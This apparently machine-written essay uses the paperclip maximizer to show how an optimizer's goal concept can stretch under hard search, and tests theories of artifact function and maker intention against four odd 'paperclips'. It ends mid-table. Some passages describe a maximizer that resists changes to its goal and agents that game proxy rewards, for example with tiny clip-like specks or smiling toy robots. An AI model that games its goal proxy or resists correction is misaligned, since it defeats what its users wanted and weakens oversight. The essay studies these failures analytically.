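# How goal concepts stretch when an optimizer searches hard, and what theories of artifact kinds say about it

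## What a goal concept is, and four ways it can stretch

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial agent, far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a machine that turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and that resists every attempt to change its goal. He argued that great intelligence need not come with humanlike motives, so the choice of a top goal matters greatly. Later retellings tend to keep that emphasis. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, sand, water, air and people all end up as paperclips. Versions of the story usually don't address what the machine would count as a paperclip.

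Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, comes close to raising it. The entry defines the agent's utility, the quantity that the agent tries to make large, as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts. In symbols:

$$U = \sum_x C(x)\,t(x)$$

The sum runs over every object $x$ in the history of the universe, $t(x)$ is how long $x$ lasts in seconds, and $C(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a paperclip and 0 otherwise. Arbital leaves $C$ undefined.

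In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks what $C$ should count: staples, C-clamps, clips only 20 nanometres long that could not grip anything that deserves the name of paper, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at first use. The 20-nanometre clip matters because a little steel would make a huge number of them. An ordinary paperclip is about three centimetres long. A copy at 20 nanometres is 1.5 million times shorter, its wire is two or three atoms thick, and the steel in one ordinary clip would make about three billion billion of them. A half-joking forum post, *but what if we actually want to maximize paperclips*, points out that very small clips would fall apart sooner, since a wire one atom wide breaks when it loses a single atom. But under Arbital's formula, their short lives would hardly matter. If each tiny clip lasted a hundredth of a second,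 the whole batch would contribute as much utility as one ordinary clip that lasted a billion years. So if $C$ is 1 for the tiny clips, the machine has a strong reason to make them and almost none to make anything that an office could use.

A commenter under the same post objects that this is no puzzle, because any particular AI has some specific goal and need not settle what a paperclip is, just as an autopilot need not settle what an optimal flight path is. That seems right about the machine, which may classify every case without difficulty. But the people who asked for paperclips have a concept too, and the trouble comes from the difference between their concept and the machine's. Another commenter observes that the same difficulty arises for goals such as happiness or consent once an AI meets situations nobody had in mind.

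According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the story to be about people who give a machine the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has since said the intended lesson was that people give the machine some other goal and its internal processes converge on an arbitrary one, such as making molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. On Yudkowsky's reading, nobody asked for paperclips, so there is no user's concept of a paperclip for the machine to depart from. The discussion below uses the more familiar reading, in which someone did ask for them.

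### Goal concepts, proxies and optimization pressure

A goal concept is the concept that settles which things count towards an agent's goal. In the formula above it is the function $C$. Its extension is everything it applies to, actual or possible, and its boundary separates those things from everything else. Possible things matter because two concepts can agree on every paperclip that has ever existed and still differ on 20-nanometre ones, and a powerful enough optimizer can turn tonnes of steel into the objects on which they differ. A goal concept stretches when it comes to apply to things that its original users would not accept as members.

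Designers rarely have the users' own concept in a form that a machine can compute, so they use a measurable proxy, such as the score that a trained detector gives to photographs of a factory's output. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, meaning the behaviour that is normal before anyone optimizes. In the paper's traffic example, average speed stands in for commute time because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among typical human drivers. That correlation may not hold under a policy that pushes speed as high as it will go. If the new policy earns less true reward than typical human driving does, the paper classes it as reward hacking. An agent that optimizes only a detector's score has, in effect, taken the detector as its goal concept, and the detector's errors become part of that concept's extension.

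Optimization pressure is how hard a search selects for a high score. The simplest case is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a system generates $n$ candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of language models under imperfect reward scores, uses $n$ as its measure of pressure. Selection shifts the kept outputs away from what the generator normally produces. The size of that shift, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another), is at most

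$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the limit is 0 for a single candidate, about 0.64 for four, and about 4.55 for 256, the number of samples the study drew per prompt. The expression does not depend on the scorer, so two paperclip detectors at the same $n$ face the same pressure, and if one lets through more false clips, the fault lies in the detector. Pressure is not always harmful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one, and describes an earlier experiment in which the true reward first rose with the divergence and then declined.

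### Objects as points in a space of properties

Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008) describes each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every property it might have, such as mass, volume or colour. Similar objects lie close together. Robins and sparrows form tight groups next to each other near the middle of the bird cluster, penguins and ostriches lie farther out, and Abraham Lincoln is far outside it. There may be no set of properties that all members of a cluster have and everything else lacks. "Feathered flying thing" is a good enough definition of a bird because it leads a listener to the right cluster, even though penguins do not fly.

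Peter Gärdenfors had earlier developed a more formal version, the theory of conceptual spaces, in a 2000 book. The usual example is colour. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) describes every shade as having a location on dimensions such as hue, and colour categories as regions that overlap at the edges. *Y & X* (2026), a paper on logics that grew out of the theory, adds that natural properties are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Convexity rules out holes and separate pieces, but it does not limit how far a region extends. For example, everything on one side of a flat plane forms an infinite convex region.

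Examples alone do little to fix the region. Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) works through a textbook case in which a machine must learn which days are good for tennis. A day has one of three kinds of sky, and two possible values each for temperature, humidity and wind, which makes 24 possible days. A concept, in the machine-learning sense, is a rule that includes some days and excludes the others, so there are $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, concepts. Each labelled day halves the number of rules that fit. After three labelled days, $2^{21}$ rules remain, over two million, and they all agree about those three days but differ about the rest. A learner can classify the remaining days only because it considers a small family of simple rules from the start. The same holds for paperclips. The clips on people's desks rule out very little, so how the learner classifies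 things very unlike them depends mostly on which kinds of rule it prefers.

Readers of Yudkowsky's posts have fairly complained that nobody has said what the dimensions of the space are. The choice matters for artifacts. If the dimensions cover only an object's shape, size and material, two identical clips occupy the same point, whoever made them and whatever happened to them afterwards. If they also cover history and surroundings, the two clips can lie far apart. Petersen makes the same point about prototypes. If we show a machine a clip and ask for more things like it, we haven't specified whether "like" refers to the clip's history or to the dust on its surface.

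### Four ways of stretching

In the simplest case, a goal concept stretches without any change to the rule. The agent searches farther, or compares more candidates, and reaches a region where its concept and the users' had always disagreed. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of an AI whose task is to make humans happy and whose definitions rest on features such as smiles and certain hormones. Tiny toy robots with a painted smile and some hormones around the processor would satisfy those definitions. Armstrong argues that such definitions do a decent job of sorting things that actually exist but a terrible job of sorting things that could exist.

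A goal concept can stretch in a second way when the population of objects changes. Factories, breeding or genetic engineering, perhaps used by the optimizer itself, can make objects common that used to be rare or absent. In research on data that change over time, *Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule doesn't, from concept drift, in which the same input gets a different label at a later date. *CaDrift* (2026) illustrates covariate shift with bad weather, which changes how cars look to a camera but not what a car is. Whether a new population alters a goal concept or only shows how the existing concept applies to new cases depends on how the agent holds the concept. The boundary will move with the population if the agent keeps redrawing it around the clusters it observes, but not if the agent has fixed it in the space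 of properties. In Armstrong's example, somebody breeds a great many penguin-like mammals, and penguins come to belong more naturally with them than with birds.

The agent may also revise its ontology, the set of entities and states it uses to model the world. A rule about wires and sheets of paper does not apply directly to a model that contains only fields and particles. The agent has to replace it with a rule in the new terms, and several replacements may classify every ordinary clip the same way but differ on stranger things. The standard example is the diamond maximizer, an agent that must keep making diamond as its theory of physics changes. Unlike a longer search, a change of ontology changes the rule, even if the agent rewrote it to keep the goal the same.

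Training can also alter the rule unintentionally. A neural network stores whatever concept of a paperclip it has in numerical weights. Further training adjusts those weights, sometimes for an unrelated task, and this may shift the concept's boundary. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes searching a conceptual space from modifying the space in which future searches take place. Hard search under a fixed rule does the first, while new ontologies and further training do the second.

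If a rule stays the same, a tester could in principle find its faults before anyone switches the optimizer on, because they are there from the start. But if the rule later changes, those tests are evidence about a concept the agent no longer uses. The four ways can also occur together, as when an agent fills the world with odd new clips and then trains on photographs of them.

### Four test objects

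Whether a case counts as stretching depends on what the users would accept, and for paperclips that is less obvious than it looks. Four objects show the difficulty. Two of them, the speck and the clip in a world without paper, come from Petersen's questions.

| Object | Looks like a paperclip | Could hold paper, if there were any | Paper exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary clip that nobody ever uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
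| A microscopic clip-shaped speck | In shape, not in size | No | Yes |
| A new device that holds paper but looks nothing like a clip | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary clip made after all paper is gone | Yes | Yes | No |

Simple rules classify these objects quite differently. The forum post on maximizing paperclips defines a paperclip by its shape, as any wire bent into the form of Clippy, the old Microsoft mascot, without the eyes. That rule counts the speck as a paperclip but not the new device. A rule about the capacity to hold paper does the reverse. Both rules count the unused clip, as nearly everyone would, and the clip made after the paper has gone, which is more contentious. Petersen notes that if a paperclip must have a real chance of being useful, the maximizer becomes considerably less threatening. Turning all the paper and all the people into clips would destroy the conditions its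 products need to count as paperclips.

Whether something is gold, a natural kind, is less open to argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that everything classified as gold shares an atomic structure, which identifies a chemical element regardless of the classifiers' interests. However far a gold maximizer searched, whether a strange new nugget was gold would still depend on the protons in its atoms. Artifacts, on the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, are objects that someone makes intentionally for a purpose, and artifact kinds are kinds of such objects, like paperclip or chair. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, the philosopher Amie Thomasson (2003) argues that these kinds depend on human beliefs and intentions in a way that protects people from certain sorts of ignorance and error about them. Not everyone accepts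 such a sharp contrast. Hilary Putnam extended to words like "pencil" the theory that what "gold" refers to depends on the nature of the stuff itself, and a thesis by Olivero describes the debate that followed as still open. If the contrast holds even roughly, though, laboratory analysis alone could not show whether the speck or the new device is a paperclip, because the answer would also depend on what paperclips are for or what their makers had in mind.

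## Theories on which function makes a thing a paperclip

The word "paperclip" describes a job. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, list it with "screwdriver" and "computer" among the many artifact names of this sort, and it is natural to conclude that a paperclip is anything whose job is to hold sheets of paper together. Philosophers call the general view function essentialism. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, breaks it into two claims: every artifact has at least one function, and for every artifact kind there is a function that all its members have and nothing else has. If the second claim is true, it fills in the rule $C$ that Arbital left undefined:

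$$C(x)=1 \iff x \text{ has the function of holding sheets of paper together}$$

This depends on what it means for a thing to "have" a function. A clip still in its box isn't holding anything, and a clip made of wire too soft to grip never will, yet both seem to be paperclips. Fingers can hold paper together but aren't paperclips. Juvshik makes the same point with a car, which can squeeze juice from oranges by driving over them but isn't a juicer. So most function essentialists mean a thing's proper function, which is what it is supposed to do, even if it can't. They then have to explain where proper functions come from.

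### Functions from a thing's history

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defines a thing's function by its history. Suppose that earlier items did a certain job, $F$, partly because they had certain properties. A new item has $F$ as a "direct proper function" if it is a copy of those items, or a copy of a copy, with the same properties, and if it exists because they did $F$. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and pass on the genes for hearts. Ordinary paperclips have the function of holding paper because earlier loops of springy wire gripped it, people bought more of them for that reason, and factories kept copying the shape. *Biofunctions* (Millikan 2002) adds that the lineage must have survived because of traits that set it apart from actual competitors. Without that condition, every stage of any repeating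 cycle would have a function, since each stage helps bring about its own return.

Copying cannot explain the function of something entirely new. Millikan covers such cases with "derived proper functions", which a thing gets from whatever produced it. For example, a chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match the animal's surroundings. When the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism has the function of turning the skin brown, and the brown has the function of hiding the chameleon, even if no chameleon was ever that exact shade before. Millikan thinks human intentions work in much the same way, because an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sets out to make a can opener gives the result the function of opening cans, even if it works in a completely new way or doesn't work.

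On this account, a thing's present appearance and abilities do not give it a function. Millikan argues that a piece of driftwood isn't an oar, however closely it resembles one. If stray molecules came together by chance as a perfect double of a person, the double's heart would have no function, not even that of pumping blood. A scrap of wire that fell into the shape of a paperclip by chance would have no function either. A rule $C$ based on this account would require information about where an object came from, which a photograph of the object can't show.

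Many people think the accidental double refutes the theory. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, so imaginary cases do not count against it. She adds that in the actual world, things with the right abilities always have the right history, so present abilities are an infallible sign of function. That may be true of the things that have existed so far, but few of them came from a search for things that show the sign. An optimizer that selects for signs of a paperclip, such as a detector's score, can efficiently produce those signs without the history.

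Elder (2004), in *Real Natures and Familiar Objects*, argues that familiar objects have essential properties, which we can often discover by observation. For Elder many artifact kinds are copied kinds, whose members, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, share three features:

- a distinctive shape or make-up;
- a proper function, which comes from a process that copies things of that shape because earlier ones performed well;
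- a historically proper placement, meaning a position among other things like the one in which earlier members did their work.

Cat whiskers and floor lamps both meet Elder's conditions for a copied kind. Whiskers are touch receptors of a certain form in a certain place on the cat, and floor lamps stand among furniture and light rooms. Elder holds that the history of copying shapes what an artisan does, largely or entirely independently of the artisan's will, so copied kinds are as independent of our minds as natural kinds are. If that is right, an optimizer could in principle work out what counts as a paperclip by studying how people came to copy clips, without asking anyone's opinion.

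### Functions from present roles and plans

Robert Cummins argues in *Functional Analysis* that biologists mention a part's function to explain what a larger system can do. He denies that the function explains why the part is there. His main example is the contractile vacuole, which removes excess water from certain single-celled organisms and so keeps them from bursting in fresh water. Marine species have the vacuole too, although they have no excess water to remove. Cummins infers that the organisms' genetic plan accounts for the vacuole's presence, whatever the vacuole does. Millikan thinks this is a mistake about evolution, because a trait that helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce is part of the reason the animal exists. She still accepts Cummins's notion of function as useful for a different purpose.

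To find an object's causal-role function, we choose a system that contains the object, choose something the system can do, and break that ability down into simpler abilities of the parts. If the system is an office and the ability is keeping reports in order, a clip's function is to grip pages. The choice of system and ability is ours. A washing machine, as Millikan points out, can also rattle the dishes in the cupboard or warm the room, and nothing in the machine determines which of its abilities we should analyse. Causal-role functions also don't allow for malfunction. Clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but nothing is wrong with a cloud that produces none.

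Beth Preston accepts both proper functions and system functions, a notion taken from Cummins. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the proper function of a plate is to hold food, but a plate also works well as a saucer under a potted plant, and a stack of them can press the water out of tofu. These other roles are system functions. For proper functions, Preston uses Millikan's direct ones and leaves out the derived ones because they bring the maker's intention back in. Preston argues that makers get their intentions from their culture, which reproduces the intention to make plates along with the plates themselves.

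Houkes and Vermaas begin with what people do with objects. A use plan is a series of actions, some of which involve handling objects, that a person takes to reach a goal. Making coffee, for example, involves putting water in the pot and ground coffee in the filter. Their theory of functions is called ICE, for intention, causal role and evolution. A person justifiably ascribes a function to an object, relative to a use plan, under three conditions:

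- The person believes that the object has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of it.
- The person can justify these beliefs.
- The person has passed on the plan and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

Houkes and Vermaas then use the theory to argue against function essentialism. They argue that either functions are not the key to describing how people use and design things, or they are but must be defined through plans, which are more basic. So they propose to sort artifacts by use plan. The same aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it for a headache and a blood thinner when they take it to prevent clots. Their final definition also requires that an agent intentionally produced the object for some purpose, though not necessarily for its present use. Without that requirement, the water in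 which people wash their hair would be an artifact.

Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2024), in *Artifactual Functions*, give more weight to physical structure. They treat the function of an intentionally made object as a disposition that lasts as long as the physical features behind it. For example, when a potter shapes and dries clay so that it can hold liquid, the clay gains a new disposition. A pebble that someone picks out as a paperweight gains only a role, which it can lose without changing physically.

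### The four test objects

The table applies each account to the four test objects, assuming that a paperclip's function is to hold sheets of paper together. The philosophers did not give these verdicts themselves.

| Account | Ordinary clip that nobody uses | Clip-shaped speck | New device that holds paper | Ordinary clip made after all paper is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and derived proper functions | Yes: a copy of clips that held paper | Disputable: perhaps a malformed clip | Yes: derived from its designer's intention | Yes: it has the right history |
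| Copied kinds | Yes, if it lies where clips usually lie | No: wrong make-up and placement | No: wrong make-up | Doubtful: it cannot have the proper placement |
| Causal role | Yes, as part of an office's supplies | No: it cannot grip paper | Yes: it plays the same role | No: there is no paper-handling system |
| Preston's pluralism | Yes, by proper function | No system function; proper function disputable | At first only by system function | Yes by proper function, no by system function |
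| Use plans | Yes: the standard plan covers it | No: nobody could justify the belief that it works | Yes, once the designer passes on a plan | No: nobody can carry out the plan |
| Intended disposition | Yes: it can hold paper | No: it lacks the disposition | Yes: its maker gave it the disposition | Yes: its physical make-up is the same |

The accounts disagree most about a clip made after the paper has gone. Millikan holds that a thing may be unable to do its job, without being defective, because the conditions that helped its ancestors are missing. Such conditions matter more in Cummins's theory. Cummins suggests that if we successfully moved freshwater organisms into salt water, we would probably say the contractile vacuole had lost its function, because the ability it explained would no longer be in use. Pigeons' wings, however, would still have the function of enabling flight even if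 flying became a waste of energy, as long as pigeons kept flying. A clip without paper is more like the vacuole in salt water. It could still grip a sheet if there were one, but offices would have no pages to keep together.

The use-plan theory gives a similar result. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that a thing might stop being a member of its kind once nobody can carry out its plan, as with a car wrecked beyond repair in a crash. A clip with no paper to hold is undamaged, but its plan is just as impossible to carry out. A clip that nobody uses is also a doubtful case, because on a strict reading an object belongs to the kind only if someone handles it as part of a plan. However, Houkes and Vermaas allow socially recognized plans to settle what a thing properly is, which seems enough to count the unused clip as a paperclip.

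The speck is the hardest case for a history-based account. Its loops are copies of the loops that let ordinary clips hold paper, so it may be a malformed paperclip, made much too small. But the machine chose that size because smaller clips take fewer resources to make, and nothing that small ever held paper. The case for calling specks paperclips weakens further once the machine copies them from earlier specks because those raised the count. The success of ordinary clips then no longer explains the copying, and the specks seem to belong to a new lineage whose function, if it has one, is to raise the count.

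But the speck could also get its function from the machine. If the engineers intended the machine to produce things that hold paper, then on Millikan's theory the machine has that function, and its products may have the derived function of holding paper. Millikan stresses that a thing can have a derived function but the wrong structure to perform it, if its producer was working under abnormal conditions. Every speck would then be a defective paperclip. In the short version of the theory, however, the producer must normally perform its function by producing an item like the one in question. A machine that makes clips of every size sometimes gets paper held by producing clips, but never by producing specks. Whether the speck qualifies therefore depends on how broadly we describe what the machine makes.

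### Broken clips, first clips and neckties

Millikan's main argument for basing functions on history is that things can malfunction. A can opener that won't open a can is still a can opener. She argues that its resemblance to working can openers can't explain this, because nobody could say how much resemblance is enough. If proper functions come from history, the broken opener has the same function as the others. On a causal-role account, a snapped paperclip doesn't have the function of holding paper, so it can't count as failing to perform it. Cummins can reply that his account was never meant to explain purposes, and Preston can use proper functions for such cases.

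Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction as a difference between what works and what society recognizes as proper use, which can arise because even acknowledged designers make mistakes. This account explains a faulty design more easily than a single bad clip from a good factory. The dispositional view has the most trouble with malfunction, because a clip that could never grip never had the disposition to grip. Toyoshima and colleagues leave this problem open.

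New prototypes, such as the first paperclip, are a problem for history-based accounts because they are not copies of anything. Millikan can give such a prototype a derived function. Preston can give it only a system function, and only if it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorist who excludes intentions must accept that a failed prototype has no function at all. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that any theory that bases functions on selected effects also needs derived functions.

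*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects to Millikan's account of how prototypes get their functions. The brain mechanisms behind an intention may well have biological functions, but it doesn't follow that the intention has a purpose only because of those functions. If the objection is right, a prototype's function depends on what its designer wants, and for new objects the history-based account becomes a theory about makers' intentions. This matters a good deal for an optimizer that searches among things nobody has made, since everything new it finds is a prototype.

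Some things have a purpose they could never fulfil, which Preston calls a "phantom function". One example that Juvshik repeats is the beaked mask that seventeenth-century doctors wore against the plague. The masks didn't protect anyone, but people went on making them into the nineteenth century because they believed the masks worked. The standard theory of direct proper functions requires real past success, so it implies that the masks were not for protection, which is hard to accept. If we relaxed the theory so that belief in success was enough, an optimizer could give any object the function of holding paper by convincing buyers that it held paper. The ICE theory makes this harder by requiring the belief to be justified, though a clever enough optimizer might also manufacture the justification.

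Elder acknowledges that neckties are a problem for the theory of copied kinds. They have a recognizable shape and people copy them, but they don't appear to have a proper function, so they are not a copied kind. Elder can accept this and still hold that floor lamps are one. Eaton's *Artifacts and Their Functions* defends a history-based account of artifact functions against theories that rely on makers' intentions or on current uses and capacities, but a better account of functions is little help if neckties have none. An optimizer told to make neckties couldn't use the theory of copied kinds to determine what counts as one.

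### Juvshik's case against function essentialism

Juvshik's examples of artifacts with no function include doodles from a boring meeting, towers of toy blocks and sculptures made out of paperclips. People make all of these intentionally, but they don't seem to be for anything. Randall Dipert's view suggests the reply that people do things for reasons, so the function of a doodle could be whatever reason the person had for drawing it, such as passing the time. Juvshik answers with the story of a man who builds a chair to calm down after a quarrel. Building it calms him, but the chair is for sitting on, and it would be odd to hand it to him the next time he is upset. Saying that every artifact has the function of satisfying its maker's intention adds nothing to the fact that the maker intended it to have certain features and it has them.

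Two things can share a function without belonging to the same kind. Stools and chairs both seat one person, and clocks and watches both tell the time. Staples and bulldog clips hold sheets of paper together, as paperclips do, but they are not paperclips. One response is to define functions and kinds more narrowly. Elder holds that winged corkscrews are a kind but corkscrews in general are not, and one of his examples of a real kind is the Eames 1957 desk chair. Juvshik objects that this gives up the everyday kinds that made function essentialism attractive. Narrow kinds would leave an optimizer less room to stretch the concept, but a request for paperclips would then not name a kind, and someone would have to specify a particular model.

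Conversely, a member of a kind may lack the kind's usual function. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes someone who builds a boat intending it never to go in the water. Simon Evnine replies that the boat still has the function of carrying people and goods over water because it is a boat, and that its maker's intention to use it only for show suppresses that function. Juvshik is inclined to deny this, since the maker could fairly complain to anyone who launched it that this is not what the boat is for. The two intuitions seem to me equally strong, and the example does not show much about paperclips. Staples are a more serious problem, because a machine that counted everything with the function of holding paper as a paperclip could make only staples and still meet its goal.

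Lynne Rudder Baker avoids the doodle counterexample by restricting the theory to technical artifacts, which people make for practical purposes. Juvshik objects that this only says that artifacts with functions have functions, and that we would still need an argument that they have them essentially. Paperclips are clearly practical objects, so a theory of paperclips need not account for doodles, but this is no reason to think that function alone defines them. Juvshik agrees that most artifacts have functions and that we often group them roughly by function, but recommends looking instead at the features that makers intend their products to have, which may include a function.

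### Cheap ways to satisfy a function

A theory of function should allow for malfunction, but the same allowance is a weakness in an optimizer's goal. If a paperclip that cannot hold paper is still a paperclip, a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips has no reason to make good ones. It could make Petersen's flimsy clips, which snap at first use, as long as they were copies with the right ancestry. A human manufacturer who sold such clips would lose customers, and in time people would stop copying the design. A maximizer doesn't need customers, so the process that gave clips their function would no longer keep them working.

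Requiring a working capacity rules out the flimsy clips and the speck, but a causal-role account doesn't specify which containing system matters. An optimizer could build a system in which specks grip equally tiny flakes of film, and each speck would play the role there that a paperclip plays in an office. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify which systems count and what counts as paper, and then the concept of paper could stretch. Under the dispositional view, the optimizer would have to make objects that can hold paper, but they would never have to hold any, so it could use up all the world's paper and still make objects that count as paperclips.

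The use-plan account seems to protect more of what people care about, since it requires a plan that someone can carry out. Yet one plan can cover any number of clips, and Houkes and Vermaas define the conditions for agents in general, so if machines can have justified beliefs and pass plans to each other, a few machines and a small stock of paper might be enough to keep the plan in use. The conditions for copied kinds are harder to meet with few resources, because each clip needs the right make-up, history and surroundings. But the same conditions exclude the new device that holds paper, which the people who asked for paperclips might have been glad to have.

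## Theories on which the maker's intention makes a thing a paperclip

Several theories of function fall back on the maker's intention when an object has no ancestors, but other philosophers start with that intention. Risto Hilpinen, as Thomasson reports, holds that something is an artifact in the strict sense only if an agent intentionally produces it under some description. At least one such description must be a sortal, a term like "paperclip" that tells us what sort of thing the object is. Scrap metal fails this test because nobody sets out to make it. So does a path across a field, if the walkers who wore it down were each just taking the shortest route. An optimizer selects the design of its products with great care, so they are not scrap, but it isn't obvious under which description it produces them. The description might be "paperclip" or "thing that raises the count".

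### The maker's concept

Thomasson amends Paul Bloom's proposal that something is a chair because its maker intended it to be the same sort of thing as existing and earlier chairs, and succeeded. If this intention were just a matter of pointing at existing examples and wanting to make "one of these", whatever they are, nobody could have made the first knife, because there were no knives to point at. The requirement would also be too easy to meet. Bloom himself imagines a madman who makes a tiny pile of dirt, assumes that people will happily sit on it, and calls it a chair, though nobody would agree that it is one. Thomasson concludes that the maker's intention must involve a concept with some content, which determines what would count as success.

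With "paperclip" filled in, the condition for everyday kinds is roughly this:

$C(x)=1$ only if $x$ is the product of a largely successful intention to make a paperclip. To have that intention, the maker must have a substantive concept of what paperclips are, and this concept must largely match that of some group of earlier paperclip makers, if there were any. The maker must also intend to realize the concept by giving the object the relevant features.

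The intention must be *largely successful*, which allows for some failure. A potter whose clay flies off the wheel has not made a cup, but one who ends up with a hollow cylinder that leaks may have made a bad cup. In the same way, a clip too weak to grip can still be a paperclip if its maker was trying to make a proper one.

The concept must be *substantive*, but Thomasson allows it to include features of function, structure, appearance, history or a mixture of these, and the features don't have to form a strict definition. A paperclip manufacturer's concept might cover the wire, the loops, the size and the grip.

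The concept must also *largely match* that of some group of earlier makers. This excludes the madman but allows keys to develop from cut metal into plastic hotel cards. For strict kinds, such as Peking duck or the double-breasted waistcoat, Thomasson requires the concepts to match fully, which makes the condition sufficient as well as necessary. For loose kinds, such as paperclips, the condition is only necessary, so an object that meets it may still not be a paperclip.

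On this account, the makers of a strict kind can't be badly wrong about its nature, because nothing belongs to the kind unless it largely fits their concept. Gold is different, since everyone could turn out to be badly wrong about its nature. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, explains that, on this view, an inventor can no more be wrong about what it takes to belong to the new kind than parents can be wrong about the name they are giving their child.

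The protection covers only makers, and for loose kinds it weakens as we move away from the makers' time and tradition. It also doesn't guarantee that people who think they are makers really are. James Nelson imagined that pencils turn out to be alien monitoring devices, and that the aliens have tricked us into thinking we make them and write with them. Thomasson replies that people in this story are wrong to think they have made any pencils, but nobody is wrong about what pencils are. Engineers who hand over paperclip production to an optimizer could similarly have a good concept of a paperclip but falsely believe that their factory is producing some.

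### Baker and Evnine on what the maker must intend

Koslicki (2018) explains in *Artifacts* that, for Lynne Rudder Baker, a technical artifact essentially has the proper function that its designers or producers intend for it. The maker must therefore have a use in mind, which presumably requires understanding that use, and must intend the object to serve it.

Baker also holds that an artifact malfunctions only if its function is physically possible and it fails when a competent user operates it under the intended conditions. A car that has run out of petrol isn't malfunctioning, and neither is a perpetual motion machine. A paperclip in a world without paper is like the car without petrol. It can't perform its proper function, but it still has that function and isn't malfunctioning.

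Simon Evnine holds that a clip is essentially the product of a certain act of making, and that the act essentially involves a certain intention on the maker's part. A maker who successfully sets out to produce a member of an established kind produces something that belongs to that kind essentially. If the kind has a function, the object has it too, as with the boat that was never meant to go in the water. Baker therefore requires the maker to intend the function, whereas the only intention Evnine requires is to make a paperclip.

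Baker and Evnine hold that a prototype, the first member of a new kind, must be able to perform the kind's function, according to Solís's *Artifacts’ Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects* (2025). Thomasson's 2003 condition does not include this requirement. Later members may be unable to perform the function, since for Evnine a broken member of a kind is still a member.

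### When the maker wants only a high count

Suppose an optimizer cares only about how many things satisfy its stored rule $C$. It will intend its clips to hold paper if holding paper is part of $C$, or if working clips help it make more, for instance while it still needs paying customers. Otherwise it has no such intention. It may still know that its clips can hold paper, just as a driver knows that driving wears down the tyres without aiming to wear them down.

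On Baker's view, if this machine were the only author, even a flawless clip from it would lack the function of holding paper. On Evnine's view, the same clip would have that function if the machine meant to make a paperclip and not just something that raises the count. Whether it meant to make a paperclip depends on its concept of one, and Thomasson's phrase "largely matches" is a weak safeguard here. Suppose the human makers' concept has ten features. Nine describe the wire, the loops and the finish, and the tenth is that the object holds paper. A machine's concept could have the first nine, lack the tenth, and still match the human one very well. Thomasson doesn't say that some features count for more than others, but the missing feature may matter more to the people who ordered the clips than the other nine together.

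It is also unclear whether the machine is the maker. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the claim that every member of an artifact kind is the successful product of an intention to make something of that kind. Automated factories look like counterexamples. In a modern frozen yogurt plant, machines do nearly all the measuring, mixing, heating and cooling, and apparently none of them intends to make yogurt. Juvshik answers that the plant's designers built it to make frozen yogurt, so they indirectly intend to make the yogurt. If a sophisticated AI with real mental states ran the plant, the intention could be the AI's own. Juvshik did not think any AI of the time qualified, but expected that some would fairly soon.

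The case between these two is the most relevant to an optimizer. In a footnote, Juvshik considers a learning algorithm that teaches itself to make frozen yogurt but isn't clearly an agent. Whether it has intentions depends on our theory of mind. If it has none, perhaps its output isn't frozen yogurt until somebody adopts it as frozen yogurt, or perhaps its programmer is like an inventor who works by trial and error and relies partly on chance.

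Human factories raise the same question about who the maker is. Hilary Kornblith describes Harry, who makes carabiners all day and has no idea what they are for. Juvshik replies that a "maker" can be the person who designs a thing, the person who assembles it, or the person who guides the assembly according to the design. Harry only assembles, and the intention that matters is the designer's. Thomasson goes further and counts even customers as makers if they order products under a quite specific description.

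On Thomasson's condition, the clip-shaped speck is fairly clearly not a paperclip, whoever counts as its maker. If the makers are the engineers, or the customers who ordered the clips, they intended things that office workers could use, and a vat of specks doesn't come close to that. If the machine is the maker, because it chose the design, then its concept allows clips 20 nanometres long, which no human manufacturer's concept did. Matching the engineers' written specification, which mentioned only a shape, isn't enough, because Thomasson's condition concerns the makers' concept, and people's concepts usually contain more than they remember to write down.

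The table applies the theories to the four test objects. The philosophers did not give these verdicts themselves. The verdicts assume that a human designer invented the new device, and that a machine whose only goal is a high count is the sole maker of the other three objects. The last column applies the view, discussed below, that a community's acceptance can make a thing a paperclip.

| Object | Thomasson | Baker | Evnine | Community acceptance |
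|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clip that nobody uses | Passes if the machine's concept largely matches that of human makers | No: the machine intends no use for it | Yes, if the machine set out to make a paperclip | Yes |
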